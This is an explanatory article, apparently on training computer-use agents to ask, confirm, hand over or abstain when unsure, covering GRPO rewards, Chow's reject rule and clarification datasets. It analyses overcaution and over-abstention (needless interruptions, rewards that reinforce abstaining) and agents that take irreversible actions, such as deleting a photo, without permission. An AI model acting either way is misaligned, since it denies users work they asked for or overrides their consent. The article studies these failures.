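# Training computer-use agents to ask the user or abstain when unsure

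## What a computer-use agent can do instead of acting

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface, as a person does. It receives a picture of the screen, or data describing the interface, and returns clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. Researchers also call it a GUI (graphical user interface) agent, and many such agents work on phones rather than desktop computers. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book a ticket or change a setting, and the agent works through the screens on its own.

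A computer-use agent should not act alone on some screens, because the instruction may leave out something only the user knows, the next tap may spend money, or a button's effect may be unclear. Developers therefore give agents actions that involve the user or end the task, and train them to choose these at the right moment. Any choice not to act alone is called a deferral. Deferral is hard to train because rewarding it can produce an agent that interrupts constantly, while rewarding only finished tasks can produce one that never defers.

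### The loop and the action list

OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a basic cycle in which a program sends the task to the model, runs the returned actions in order, and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen. The program repeats this until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the repeated part the "agent loop" and specifies that it runs without user input. By default, the user takes no part in the loop, and a deferral brings them back into it.

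The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on an agent from Alibaba, writes one turn of the loop as a function:

(reasoning, action) = π(instruction, current observation, history)

Here π is the policy, which is the trained model treated as a rule that turns a situation into an action. The observation is usually a screenshot, and the history holds the earlier observations, reasoning and actions. Designs differ in how much of the history they give the model. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent from vivo's AI laboratory that keeps all the model's past text but only the last few screenshots, because images take a lot of computation to process.

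BlueLM-GUI chooses from a single list of fourteen actions at every step. Seven are touches and key presses, such as click, type, swipe and long press. Three combine longer sequences, such as opening whichever installed app meets a stated need. The other four are wait, terminate, clarify and call_user. Because the probabilities of the possible outputs sum to one, training that makes a click more likely on a given screen leaves less probability for the alternatives, including asking a question.

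### Four kinds of deferral

Deferrals differ in what they demand of the user and in what becomes of the task.

| Deferral | What the user must do | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Supply information the agent lacks | The agent continues, using the answer |
| Confirmation request | Allow or forbid a step the agent has chosen | The agent takes the step, or drops it and adjusts |
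| Handover | Perform one or more steps personally | The user moves it forward; the agent may then resume |
| Abstention | Nothing, though a stated reason helps the user to try again | The task, or the step, ends uncompleted |

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the third photo" in a gallery app the agent has never used, an example adapted from one that *InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses for phone agents. The app shows a grid of pictures and a button that reverses their order. The agent can ask a clarifying question about whether to count from the newest or the oldest, and carry on once the user answers. When it has selected the picture and the delete button is on screen, it can make a confirmation request by showing the user the picture and asking whether to go ahead. If the user says no, the agent returns to the grid and continues the task. If the album is locked behind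 a fingerprint, the agent has to hand over to the user, and it resumes once the user has unlocked the album. If the album holds only two photos, the agent can abstain and report that there is no third.

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) define an instruction as feasible when it is coherent and the current screen supports it. "Click delete to save the file" is incoherent, and a request to press the red button is unsupported if every button is blue. In either case, they count ending the task as correct and clicking something else instead as an error.

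Published action lists do not exactly match the four kinds. Qwen-UI-Agent has a single ask_user action for both missing information and explicit confirmation. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) separates the two, with ask_user for clarification and request_permission for data or apps that need the user's approval. In BlueLM-GUI, clarify can ask a question or request confirmation, while call_user stops at a critical screen and returns control to the user. OpenAI's description of its Computer-Using Agent uses "user confirmation" for entering login details, but a user who types the password is performing a step, which makes it a handover. Because these labels end up in training data, an agent that learns from examples marked only ask_user gets the same signal for asking for missing information and asking for confirmation, which are different skills.

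Tests also differ in whether the task continues after the agent defers. *MobileSafetyBench* (2024) ends the attempt as soon as the agent asks for consent or refuses, so it cannot measure whether the agent would have used the reply well. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the reply into the agent's next step. A language model simulates the user and writes the reply, and the agent must proceed if the simulated user accepts a proposal and adjust if the user rejects it.

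A developer can remove one kind of deferral with a single line of instructions. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) prints the standing instructions for an agent on OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks. They let the agent act without asking for confirmation but require it to say explicitly when a task is infeasible. The desktop agents in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) have the control commands WAIT, DONE and FAIL. Only FAIL, which the agent uses to report that the task cannot be done, is a deferral. An agent that guesses is not necessarily reckless, since it may have had no way to ask.

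### Three reasons to defer

The kind of deferral that helps depends on what the agent lacks, which may be information, permission, or an understanding of the interface. The user can supply some of these more easily than others.

The user can fill a gap in the instruction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an instruction as incomplete when it omits information logically necessary to identify the intended result, and as ambiguous when its readings lead to different results. "Delete the third photo" does not say which icon to press, but the agent can find the icon without asking. The instruction can still be ambiguous, because the third photo from the newest end and the third from the oldest are usually different pictures. In an album of exactly five photos they are the same picture, so the agent does not need to ask which end to count from.

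When an agent lacks only permission, it knows what the user wants and how to do it, and the user can authorize it to proceed. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes these as cases where an action has a consequence that the model is not entitled to accept on the user's behalf, such as payment or deletion. *PhoneHarness* (2026) labels its safety tasks by how much authority the agent has. The agent may complete some tasks directly, must warn the user and get confirmation for others, and must refuse the rest or leave them to the user.

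People can disagree about how much permission an instruction to delete a photo gives an agent. The user did say "delete", so asking them to confirm can seem pedantic. But they agreed to lose the photo they had in mind, and the agent may have selected a different one. Going ahead without asking is easier to justify in an app that keeps deleted photos for a month than in one that erases them immediately.

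The agent may also misunderstand a control. It may have picked the right photo, with full permission to delete it, and still press an archive icon, mistaking it for a bin. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates estimating what a candidate action will cause from choosing among the candidates, and this error is in the estimate. Asking the user is less useful here than in the other cases, because someone new to the app may not know the icon either and may offer a guess that the agent then treats as an instruction. In some apps a long press reveals a label, so the agent can check the icon without involving the user. Otherwise, it can hand over control so the user can try, or abstain and leave the photo where it is. An agent that is confidently wrong about an icon will do none of these, since nothing prompts it to defer.

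Sometimes an agent has two reasons to defer on the same screen. Suppose the bin icon opens a dialog that offers to delete the photo from this phone or from every device on the account. The instruction doesn't say which, and the user hasn't clearly allowed the wider deletion, so the agent lacks both information and permission. Asking "From this phone only, or from all your devices?" gets both, whereas a "yes" to "Delete this photo?" would not settle which deletion the user wants. If an annotator has to label this screen with one reason, the label will omit the other, and a reward for only one kind of deferral may penalize the better question. The example from Ai and colleagues is mixed in a similar way, since the user answers a request to confirm deleting the third photo by saying that they meant the fourth.

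An agent may discover a reason to defer only after it has started a task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes obstacles that the agent can see in the instruction or the initial state from those that appear only during execution, and marks when decisive evidence first becomes available. The dialog about other devices appears during execution, because the agent cannot know about it until it presses the bin. When a task is ambiguous, *Agentic Self-Awareness* expects the agent to abstain and point out the ambiguity, while *AgentAbstain* expects it to ask a clarifying question. Whether a response to the same ambiguity is judged correct therefore depends partly on which rule the test applies.

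### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Each example pairs a situation x (instruction, history, screenshots) with a correct output y, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs over the successive pieces of text in the output, and the loss falls as the model gives each correct piece a higher probability. To teach deferral, developers include screens where the right output is a question alongside many where it is a click. BlueLM-GUI already has its clarify and call_user actions before this stage. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, the examples teach it when to involve the user and when to go ahead.

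The method is limited because annotators can cover only a fraction of the obstacles on real devices. Each example also shows that asking was right on a particular screen, but not what would have happened if the agent had guessed, so the model has to learn from the pattern across examples what made that screen different.

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, and a program or a judging model scores them. An agent that deletes the wrong photo gets a low score even if no annotator foresaw the gallery app it was using. If the agent may ask questions during training, a simulated user can answer them.

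Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives a relative advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes outputs from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and outputs from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The four attempts at the photo task below have invented rewards, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.41.

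| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which end to count from; deletes the right photo | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| Asks the same, plus one needless question; deletes the right photo | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| Abstains | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| Guesses; deletes the wrong photo | 0.0 | −1.21 |

The attempt with the needless question still has a positive advantage, and this plain form of GRPO applies that advantage to everything in the attempt. Training therefore reinforces the needless question along with the useful one, though less strongly than it reinforces the cleaner attempt. BlueLM-GUI addresses the general problem by having a judging model rate every step as necessary, harmless but useless, or off course. It then normalizes these ratings within the attempt and adds them to the attempt's advantage.

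Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the absolute size of a reward. If three attempts guess wrong and receive 0 while a fourth abstains and receives 0.2, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect completion worth 1.0 would get in its place. A small reward for abstaining can therefore strongly reinforce abstention on the tasks that the agent usually fails.

If the agent guesses and fails in all four attempts, it learns nothing from the group because every attempt has the same outcome. GRPO cannot reinforce asking a question unless at least one attempt includes one. This is a good reason to fine-tune on examples first, so that some attempts include questions. BlueLM-GUI is trained in this order. Its training discards groups whose success rate is too high or too low to be informative, and penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model, which helps preserve the boundaries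 learned earlier.

### Needless and missed deferrals

An agent can err by deferring when it could and should have acted alone (a needless deferral) or by acting alone when it should have deferred (a missed deferral). Huang and colleagues use the term over-compliance for one form of missed deferral, carrying out an infeasible instruction anyway. *AgentAbstain* calls the opposite error over-abstention and gives the example of an agent that refuses whenever an instruction departs from what it expected. A needless deferral takes a few seconds of the user's attention, while a missed one might result in a lost picture.

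Reducing missed deferrals tends to increase unnecessary ones, and vice versa, because the agent can at best estimate whether a deferral is needed, and its estimates for screens that need one overlap with its estimates for screens that don't. Suppose 10 of 100 screens call for a deferral, and the agent defers whenever its estimate of the need exceeds a cut-off. On those 10 screens, the estimate is above 0.7 for 4, between 0.3 and 0.7 for 4, and below 0.3 for 2. On the 90 screens where the agent should act alone, it is above 0.7 for 1, between 0.3 and 0.7 for 14, and below 0.3 for 75.

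With the cut-off at 0.7, the agent fails to defer in 6 cases where it should and defers needlessly in 1. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the missed deferrals to 2 but raises the needless ones to 15. Coverage, the share of cases in which the agent acts alone, falls from 95% to 77%. Increasing only the reward for asking has much the same effect, with fewer missed deferrals but more needless ones. To reduce both errors together, training has to improve the agent's estimate, so that it asks about the order of the photos in an album of six but not in an album of five.

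## When asking is worth its cost

In the example of the 100 screens, an agent with a cut-off of 0.3 interrupts more often than one with a cut-off of 0.7 and misses fewer deferrals. Which agent is better depends on these counts and on how much harm a mistake does, how much a question disrupts the user, and how likely the user is to answer correctly. Engineers have studied the same trade-off since the 1950s, at first for machines that read printed characters.

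### Chow's reject rule

A character-recognition machine can identify a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a clerk. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, assigned a loss to each outcome in advance and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rejection rule and related the error rate to the rejection rate.

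Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, give the loss on a single case, which in plain notation is

loss = 1 if the system answers wrongly, 0 if it answers correctly, c if it abstains

where c is a price between 0 and 1. If the most likely answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and abstaining has a loss of c. The system should therefore abstain when p < 1 − c, which is Chow's rule.

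With c = 0.2, the system answers only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the system only needs to determine whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

### Selective prediction

Chow's rule requires a penalty for abstaining, and developers may find it hard to say how many interruptions are as bad as one wrong deletion. Selective prediction replaces the penalty with a limit on either coverage, the share of cases the system handles alone, or the error rate among those cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the two forms. The bounded-improvement form caps the error rate and maximizes coverage, while the bounded-coverage form sets a minimum coverage and minimizes the error rate.

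Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. Its chance of being right is 0.99 on each of 60 steps, 0.90 on each of 30, and 0.60 on each of the other 10.

| The agent acts alone when p is at least | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 7.6 | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.6 | 1.0% |

A developer who tolerates an error rate of 5% would choose 90% coverage. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 gives the same result here, because it also defers only the ten steps at 0.60.

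Chow's rule and a minimum coverage target lead to different behavior when the agent moves to unfamiliar software. Suppose 50 of its 100 steps have a 0.60 chance of being right. An agent following Chow's rule defers all 50. An agent with a minimum coverage of 90% can defer only 10, so it has to act alone on the other 40. A coverage target is therefore a poor choice for an agent that will use new apps, although it does limit the number of questions the user gets.

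### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

Neither approach takes account of what happens after the system defers. In learning to defer, a person then makes the decision, and that person's mistakes count too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, compare the two losses. Let s be 1 when the model passes a case on and 0 when it decides the case itself:

rejection loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × c]

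deferral loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (human's loss + d)]

Here d is an optional fixed charge for using the person's time. If the person's loss is α on every case, setting c = α + d makes the two losses identical. If the person never makes mistakes, α is 0 and c is the charge for their time.

No single value of c works when the human's reliability varies. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented form. With a fixed c, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

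*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the optimal rule for when a system should defer to an expert. If every error has a loss of 1 and consulting the expert adds no loss, the system defers when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. The paper also allows a penalty for each consultation, in which case the system defers only when the expert's probability of being right exceeds its own by at least that penalty.

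Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and its deferral rule together. In an example they construct, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group well. Joint training lets it specialize in the smaller group and defer to the expert on the rest. By the same reasoning, if users know what they want but don't know the software, the agent's training should focus on the software.

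### The threshold for one agent step

Suppose an agent has chosen an action that is right with probability p, and a wrong action costs L minutes. A question costs q minutes. The user's answer is right with probability h, and the agent follows it. The expected costs are

acting alone: (1 − p) × L

asking: q + (1 − h) × L

Asking is cheaper when q + (1 − h)L < (1 − p)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule:

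ask when p < h − q/L

This is Chow's rule with a deferral penalty of c = (1 − h) + q/L, where 1 − h is the user's chance of being wrong and q/L is the loss from asking the question as a fraction of the loss from a mistake.

Suppose a mistake wastes 20 minutes and a question takes 1 minute. A user who has a particular photo in mind might answer correctly 95% of the time, so the agent should ask when p, its probability of choosing the right photo on its own, is below 0.95 − 1/20 = 0.90. If the agent is 80% sure which photo the user means, it loses an expected 4 minutes by acting alone and 2 minutes by asking.

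Now suppose the agent is 80% sure what an icon does, and the user does not know the software either. With h = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.45. Asking loses 11 minutes on average, and acting alone loses 4. The agent is equally confident in both cases, but it should ask about the photo and not about the icon. An agent trained to ask whenever its confidence drops below one fixed level will therefore get one of these cases wrong.

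Most of the 11 minutes comes from following a bad answer. An agent can instead treat the answer as evidence and weigh it against what it already believes. *Value of Information* (2026) bases its rule for asking on this idea. For each possible question, the agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer and averages over the answers. It then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest positive result, or acts without asking if no result is positive. If the icon has two possible meanings and the user picks one at random, the answer gives no information. The agent then keeps its own choice, and the total is 5 minutes instead of 11. This works only if the agent can tell that the user is guessing.

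*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of calculation with a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers and scores the actions it would take after each one. The agent asks the user only when the estimated value of asking, after subtracting penalties for asking, exceeds the value of acting without asking.

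One test of REVOIR used questions with several possible meanings. A variant of REVOIR that chose clarifying questions by how much uncertainty they removed came close to it in correctness, as did a method that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, these alternatives needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. Some uncertainty doesn't affect which action is best, so asking about it wastes the user's time. For example, if the user wants the third photo deleted from an album of five, the agent doesn't need to know which end to count from, because the middle photo is third from both ends.

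The other test used a text simulation of household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences. REVOIR, given example users but no further training, satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Language models simulated the users in both tests, and neither test involved a screen, so the results are better evidence for the method of choosing questions than for how a computer-use agent would perform.

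More reasoning alone did not produce the same behavior. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent above its low setting, the agent asked for very few clarifications. They suggest that it uses the extra reasoning mostly to compose a better answer, and little of it to decide whether to ask.

### Exploring before asking

A computer-use agent can often find out more without asking the user. Suppose that reading an icon's tooltip takes 0.5 minutes and raises the agent's chance of choosing correctly from 0.80 to 0.97. If a wrong choice loses 20 minutes, the expected time lost is 0.5 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.1 minutes.

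| Option at p = 0.80 | Immediate cost | Expected cost of a mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 minutes |
| Ask a user who is right 95% of the time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 minutes |
| Ask a user who is right 50% of the time, and follow the answer | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 minutes |
| Read the tooltip, then act | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 minutes |

Reading the tooltip is better than asking either user or acting at once. It beats acting at once as long as p is below 0.97 − 0.5/20 = 0.945. Asking would beat it only if the user were right more than 99.5% of the time. A training setup that offers only "act" and "ask" leaves out the best choice on this screen.

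Exploration helps only when the agent can find the answer by looking. A tooltip can show what an icon does but not which photo the user has in mind. The exploratory step also has to be harmless. A long press that opens a label is usually safe, but pressing an unknown button to see what happens may itself be the mistake the agent is trying to avoid.

An agent cannot gain the user's permission by exploring or by raising p. As L grows, the threshold for acting alone, h − q/L, approaches h but never exceeds it, so with h = 0.95, an agent that is 99% sure would act alone however serious the possible loss. This rule is reasonable when the agent and the user are both estimating a fact, such as what an icon does, but wrong when the action is acceptable only if the user agrees to it.

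### Where the assumptions fail

The agent has to estimate p to apply the threshold, and its estimate can be wrong. If an agent is right 80% of the time on steps where it estimates 95%, it acts alone and loses 4 minutes on average, when asking would have taken 2. An error is harmless if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the threshold. For example, an agent that estimates 92% when the true figure is 97% still correctly acts alone.

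Mao and colleagues warn that confidence thresholds can fail when a model is not calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right. They train a separate function, called a rejector, to decide when to abstain. Estimating p for an agent is hard, and estimating h is no easier, because the same user may be reliable about photos but not about icons.

The rule also treats steps as independent, but an early mistake can spoil the steps that build on it. If an agent misreads the order of the photos at step 2 and the user notices at step 30, L has to include the work in between. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) studies this problem in models that produce a sequence one item at a time, where an expert's correction to an early item can prevent errors in later ones. The system either defers single items to the expert or hands over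 everything from a chosen point onward. In tests on route planning and news summarization, both approaches gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than handing over the whole sequence.

A question can also be more valuable when several steps depend on its answer. If a user wants five photos deleted by position, one answer about the order settles all five deletions. With 20 minutes at stake on each, q/L falls from 1/20 to 1/100, and the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.94.

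The same answer is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper bound:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on the missing information)

Researchers measured the effect on 84 tasks with some information removed, using agents that call tools, repair code or work through office tasks. They disabled the agents' ability to ask and inserted the missing information at fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the task. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

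Timing mattered most on a set of short tool-use tasks, where the missing information was often the goal itself. Agents that received the goal 10% of the way through solved 78% of these tasks, close to the 80% they solved when they had it from the start. Success fell to 50% when the goal arrived at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point, about the same as the 40% for agents that never received it. Clarifying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost value more slowly. Success fell from 46% at the 10% point to 36% at the halfway point, compared with 33% without clarification. That 3-point difference is small for a sample of 28 task-model pairs.

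Gulati and colleagues' results support asking about the goal early, but they do not justify withholding a question because it is late. On the code-repair tasks, agents that received the goal 90% of the way through solved 71%, compared with 46% for agents that never received it. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking.

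A third assumption is that every question has the same cost, but a one-word choice takes less effort than explaining a preference. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore base the cost on message length. Messages up to a word limit have no cost, and beyond it the cost rises steadily until the message is twice that long. The cost also depends on the user's situation. A question that takes a few seconds to answer at a desk may go unseen for an hour during a meeting, and the agent then has to include the delay in q.

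Finally, L depends on whether someone can undo the mistake. If restoring a deleted photo takes 1 minute, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.95 − 1, which is below zero, so the agent should never ask. A question would take as long as the repair. This assumes the user notices that the wrong photo is gone. If they notice 90% of the time and otherwise lose the full 20 minutes, the average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 minutes, and the threshold rises to about 0.61.

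To test the effect of allowing corrections, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran two versions of their question-answering task, one where the assistant's answer ended the conversation and one where the simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer total clarifications (questions plus corrections) when corrections were available, while every other method needed more. The simulated user corrected answers that missed the point, which makes acting first look safer than it would be with a person who rarely checks.

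### Several agents and one person

When one person oversees several agents, a question to the user also delays the other agents that are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation. Each agent has one task that lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. The agent may find it in existing records or get it from the person. It also has some work it can do without that information.

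In each of a series of equal time periods, an agent can search the records, do a unit of independent work, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. Delay, searching, notifying the person and answering each carry a penalty. Wang and colleagues assume that answers and successful searches are always correct, that the system knows all the probabilities, and that an agent never acts on a guess. Missed deferrals therefore can't occur in this model, and the agent decides only how and when to get the information.

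An agent with no independent work left should search until it reaches a certain number of failures and then ask. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After asking, it should keep searching while the person is unavailable, as long as

chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period ÷ chance that the person is available) > cost of a search

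In one of their examples, delay and answers each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The bracket equals 3, so another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above about 3%. The agent asks at once if notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can continue that work while it waits for an answer. If it has nothing else to do, waiting wastes time, so it should try a promising search first. In another example, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A computer-use agent filling in a long form can likewise ask about one missing entry while it completes the others.

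Letting an agent withdraw a question has a similar effect. Asking early is less risky if the agent can keep searching and cancel the question when it finds the answer. In the same example, this option lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but it too raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent times them well, even when the user's attention is valuable.

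When several agents have questions, the one a person should answer first depends on which other tasks are waiting. Wang and colleagues describe an urgent task A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose answer probably is not. With only these two, the person should answer A. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because the search will probably succeed and free them for the third task. A score calculated from each task alone cannot produce both decisions.

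The proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other and adds up these delays. Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking or searching once and then asking. Most of this reduction comes from deciding well for each task separately, since a policy that did so but ignored delays to other tasks had a cost only about 1% higher on average. The delays matter more in larger groups. With 48 tasks, the proposed policy's cost was as much as 12% lower than that of the policy that ignored them, because it searched more and asked less.

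Wang and colleagues also ran purchasing tasks with language-model agents in groups of four. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the policy saved an average of 11% over the one that ignored delays to other agents. The savings varied widely, and there were only ten groups. When searching was still expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same. The agents made no mistakes on these tasks, so the experiment tested the scheduling of questions but not what happens when an agent misreads a record or guesses.

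## Learning from examples when to ask a question

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the estimates that the threshold rule requires, because the model learns to ask on screens similar to those where its training examples contain a question. Such examples are hard to find because recordings of people using apps contain clicks and typing but no questions, since the people already knew what they were meant to do. Two research groups created examples in 2025, one by deleting details from existing instructions and the other by having people label screenshots.

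### Making questions by deleting information

*Navi-plus* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) starts from AndroidControl and Mind2Web, two collections of recorded phone and web tasks. Each recording pairs a written instruction with the steps a person took to carry it out. For example, an instruction might be to order a tube of blue oil paint with express delivery. A vision-language model uses the screenshot to describe each recorded action in a short phrase, such as "select express delivery". A text model, DeepSeek-V3, then classifies each step as informative, meaning that it makes a choice, or transactional, such as pressing a button to continue.

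For an informative step, DeepSeek-V3 finds the words in the instruction that the step depends on and removes them, leaving "order a tube of blue oil paint". It also writes a question for the agent and an answer for the user. The answer must state the user's intention, such as "I'd like it by express", rather than an operation, such as "tap the second option". The finished example contains the shortened instruction, an ASK action added at the step that needs the missing detail, and the answer. The agent learns to ask when it reaches the delivery page. No earlier step depended on the delivery method, so asking this late wastes no work, although the user may have stopped watching by then.

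Deleting details takes little effort, and the developer knows exactly what is missing and where it matters. The labels still contain errors, however. Human checkers accepted 90% of the judgments about which steps were informative. DeepSeek-V3 also works only from text when it writes the question, so it may write one that the screen already answers. For instance, an example can teach the agent to ask which delivery option the user wants even when the shop offers only express delivery.

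### Does asking restore performance?

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, SpiritSight-Agent-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and tested them on recordings. The model predicts an action for each stored screenshot. Ordinary scoring counts the prediction as correct if it matches the recorded action, so it penalizes an agent that asks early. If the recording has a click at step 2 and the question at step 4, asking at step 2 counts as an error.

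Their two-stream scoring accepts a question at or before the marked step. When the agent asks early, the program adds the stored question and answer to the history and runs the model again to get the click. The table gives the share of correct steps and, in brackets, the share of tasks in which every step was correct.

| Setting on AndroidControl | SpiritSight-Agent-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
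| Full instruction | 67.6% (24.2%) | 55.4% (10.0%) |
| One detail missing, no asking | 59.6% (16.7%) | 51.3% (8.7%) |
| One detail missing, asking, ordinary scoring | 62.5% (18.7%) | 52.6% (9.5%) |
| One detail missing, asking, two-stream scoring | 67.2% (23.1%) | 55.1% (10.6%) |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that agents able to ask can "fully recover their performance". Step success does return to more than 99% of its original level, but about two thirds of the recovery appears only under two-stream scoring. That scoring is fairer to the agent, since a real user would answer the early question and the task would go on. But it does not penalize early questions, and every test instruction has a gap, so an agent that asked on the first screen of every task would lose nothing for its timing.

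A larger problem with the claim is that the answer restores the detail that DeepSeek-V3 deleted from the instruction, so the agent again has everything the original instruction said. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a detail from a reply about as well as one from the instruction. It does not show what happens when a user replies "whichever is cheaper", misremembers, or wants to know what the options are.

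The agents also missed many of the marked questions. The "timing accuracy" above 93% that Cheng and colleagues report matches their precision, the share of the agent's questions that counted as well timed. Recall, the share of marked points at which the agent asked, follows from precision and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall):

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

For SpiritSight, this is 0.603 × 0.935 / (1.870 − 0.603), or about 44%, and for Qwen it is about 42%. Neither figure changes under ordinary scoring, which suggests that the two-stream method counts early questions as neither errors nor hits. The share of tasks in which the model asks a question at some point may therefore be higher.

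Even under ordinary scoring, though, success on the steps after the marked point returned to slightly above its original level for both models. This is probably because the recorded history contains the question and answer whether or not the agent asked. If so, most of the recovery comes from having the answer rather than from the agent's ability to ask.

The original loss also varies with the tasks. On Mind2Web, removing one detail cut SpiritSight's step success from 45.3% to 26.3% and its whole-task success from 8.8% to 2.1%. An agent that asked well could regain much more there, but the recovery figures cover only AndroidControl.

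### Judging the screen before acting

Deletion produces only one kind of difficulty, a missing detail. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) cover more kinds by collecting 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites. About 40% show normal situations. The rest show what they call untrustworthy scenarios, in which the agent should ask a question. People labeled each screenshot with its scenario and the correct action, and wrote a question and a user's answer for the untrustworthy ones.

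| Scenario | Typical case | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing | The instruction omits a needed detail | Information |
| Multiple choices | Several options fit the instruction | Information |
| Sensitive action | A control would give an app access to the user's location | Permission |
| Environmental anomaly | A pop-up, lost connection or crash interrupts the task | Sometimes nothing |

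The last row is doubtful. In an example that Wu and colleagues print, the user's answer to an anomaly is to click "CLOSE". An agent that can read the button could have closed the window itself, so the example teaches the agent to defer to the user when it doesn't need to.

For each screen, the trained agent, VeriOS-Agent, receives the instruction and the screenshot and names the scenario before it gives an action. If it names the scenario as normal, it must give an ordinary action, such as a click, which the program carries out. If it names any of the other four scenarios, it must give the action ASK, with a question for the user. An error in naming the scenario therefore leads to an error in the action. For example, an agent that mistakes a permission dialog for a normal screen cannot ask the user about it.

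After the user replies, the model runs again on the same screenshot, this time with the question and answer in its input. It is not allowed to ask another question on this pass. Wu and colleagues added this rule to stop the agent from asking repeatedly, but it also forces the agent to act when the reply is unclear. If the agent asks which photo to delete and the user says "the blurry one" when two are blurry, the agent must take some other action before it can ask again. It could press the back button, which counts as an ordinary action, but only if it has been trained to back out when an answer is vague.

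### One screenshot, two training samples

Each screenshot supplies one sample for asking and one for using the answer. *ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the method in a phone agent, explains how the two samples differ. The asking sample contains no earlier question or answer, and its correct output is ASK if the screen calls for a question and an ordinary action otherwise. The answer sample includes the question and the user's reply, and its correct output is always an ordinary action.

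For the photo task, the two samples would look like this:

| Sample | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
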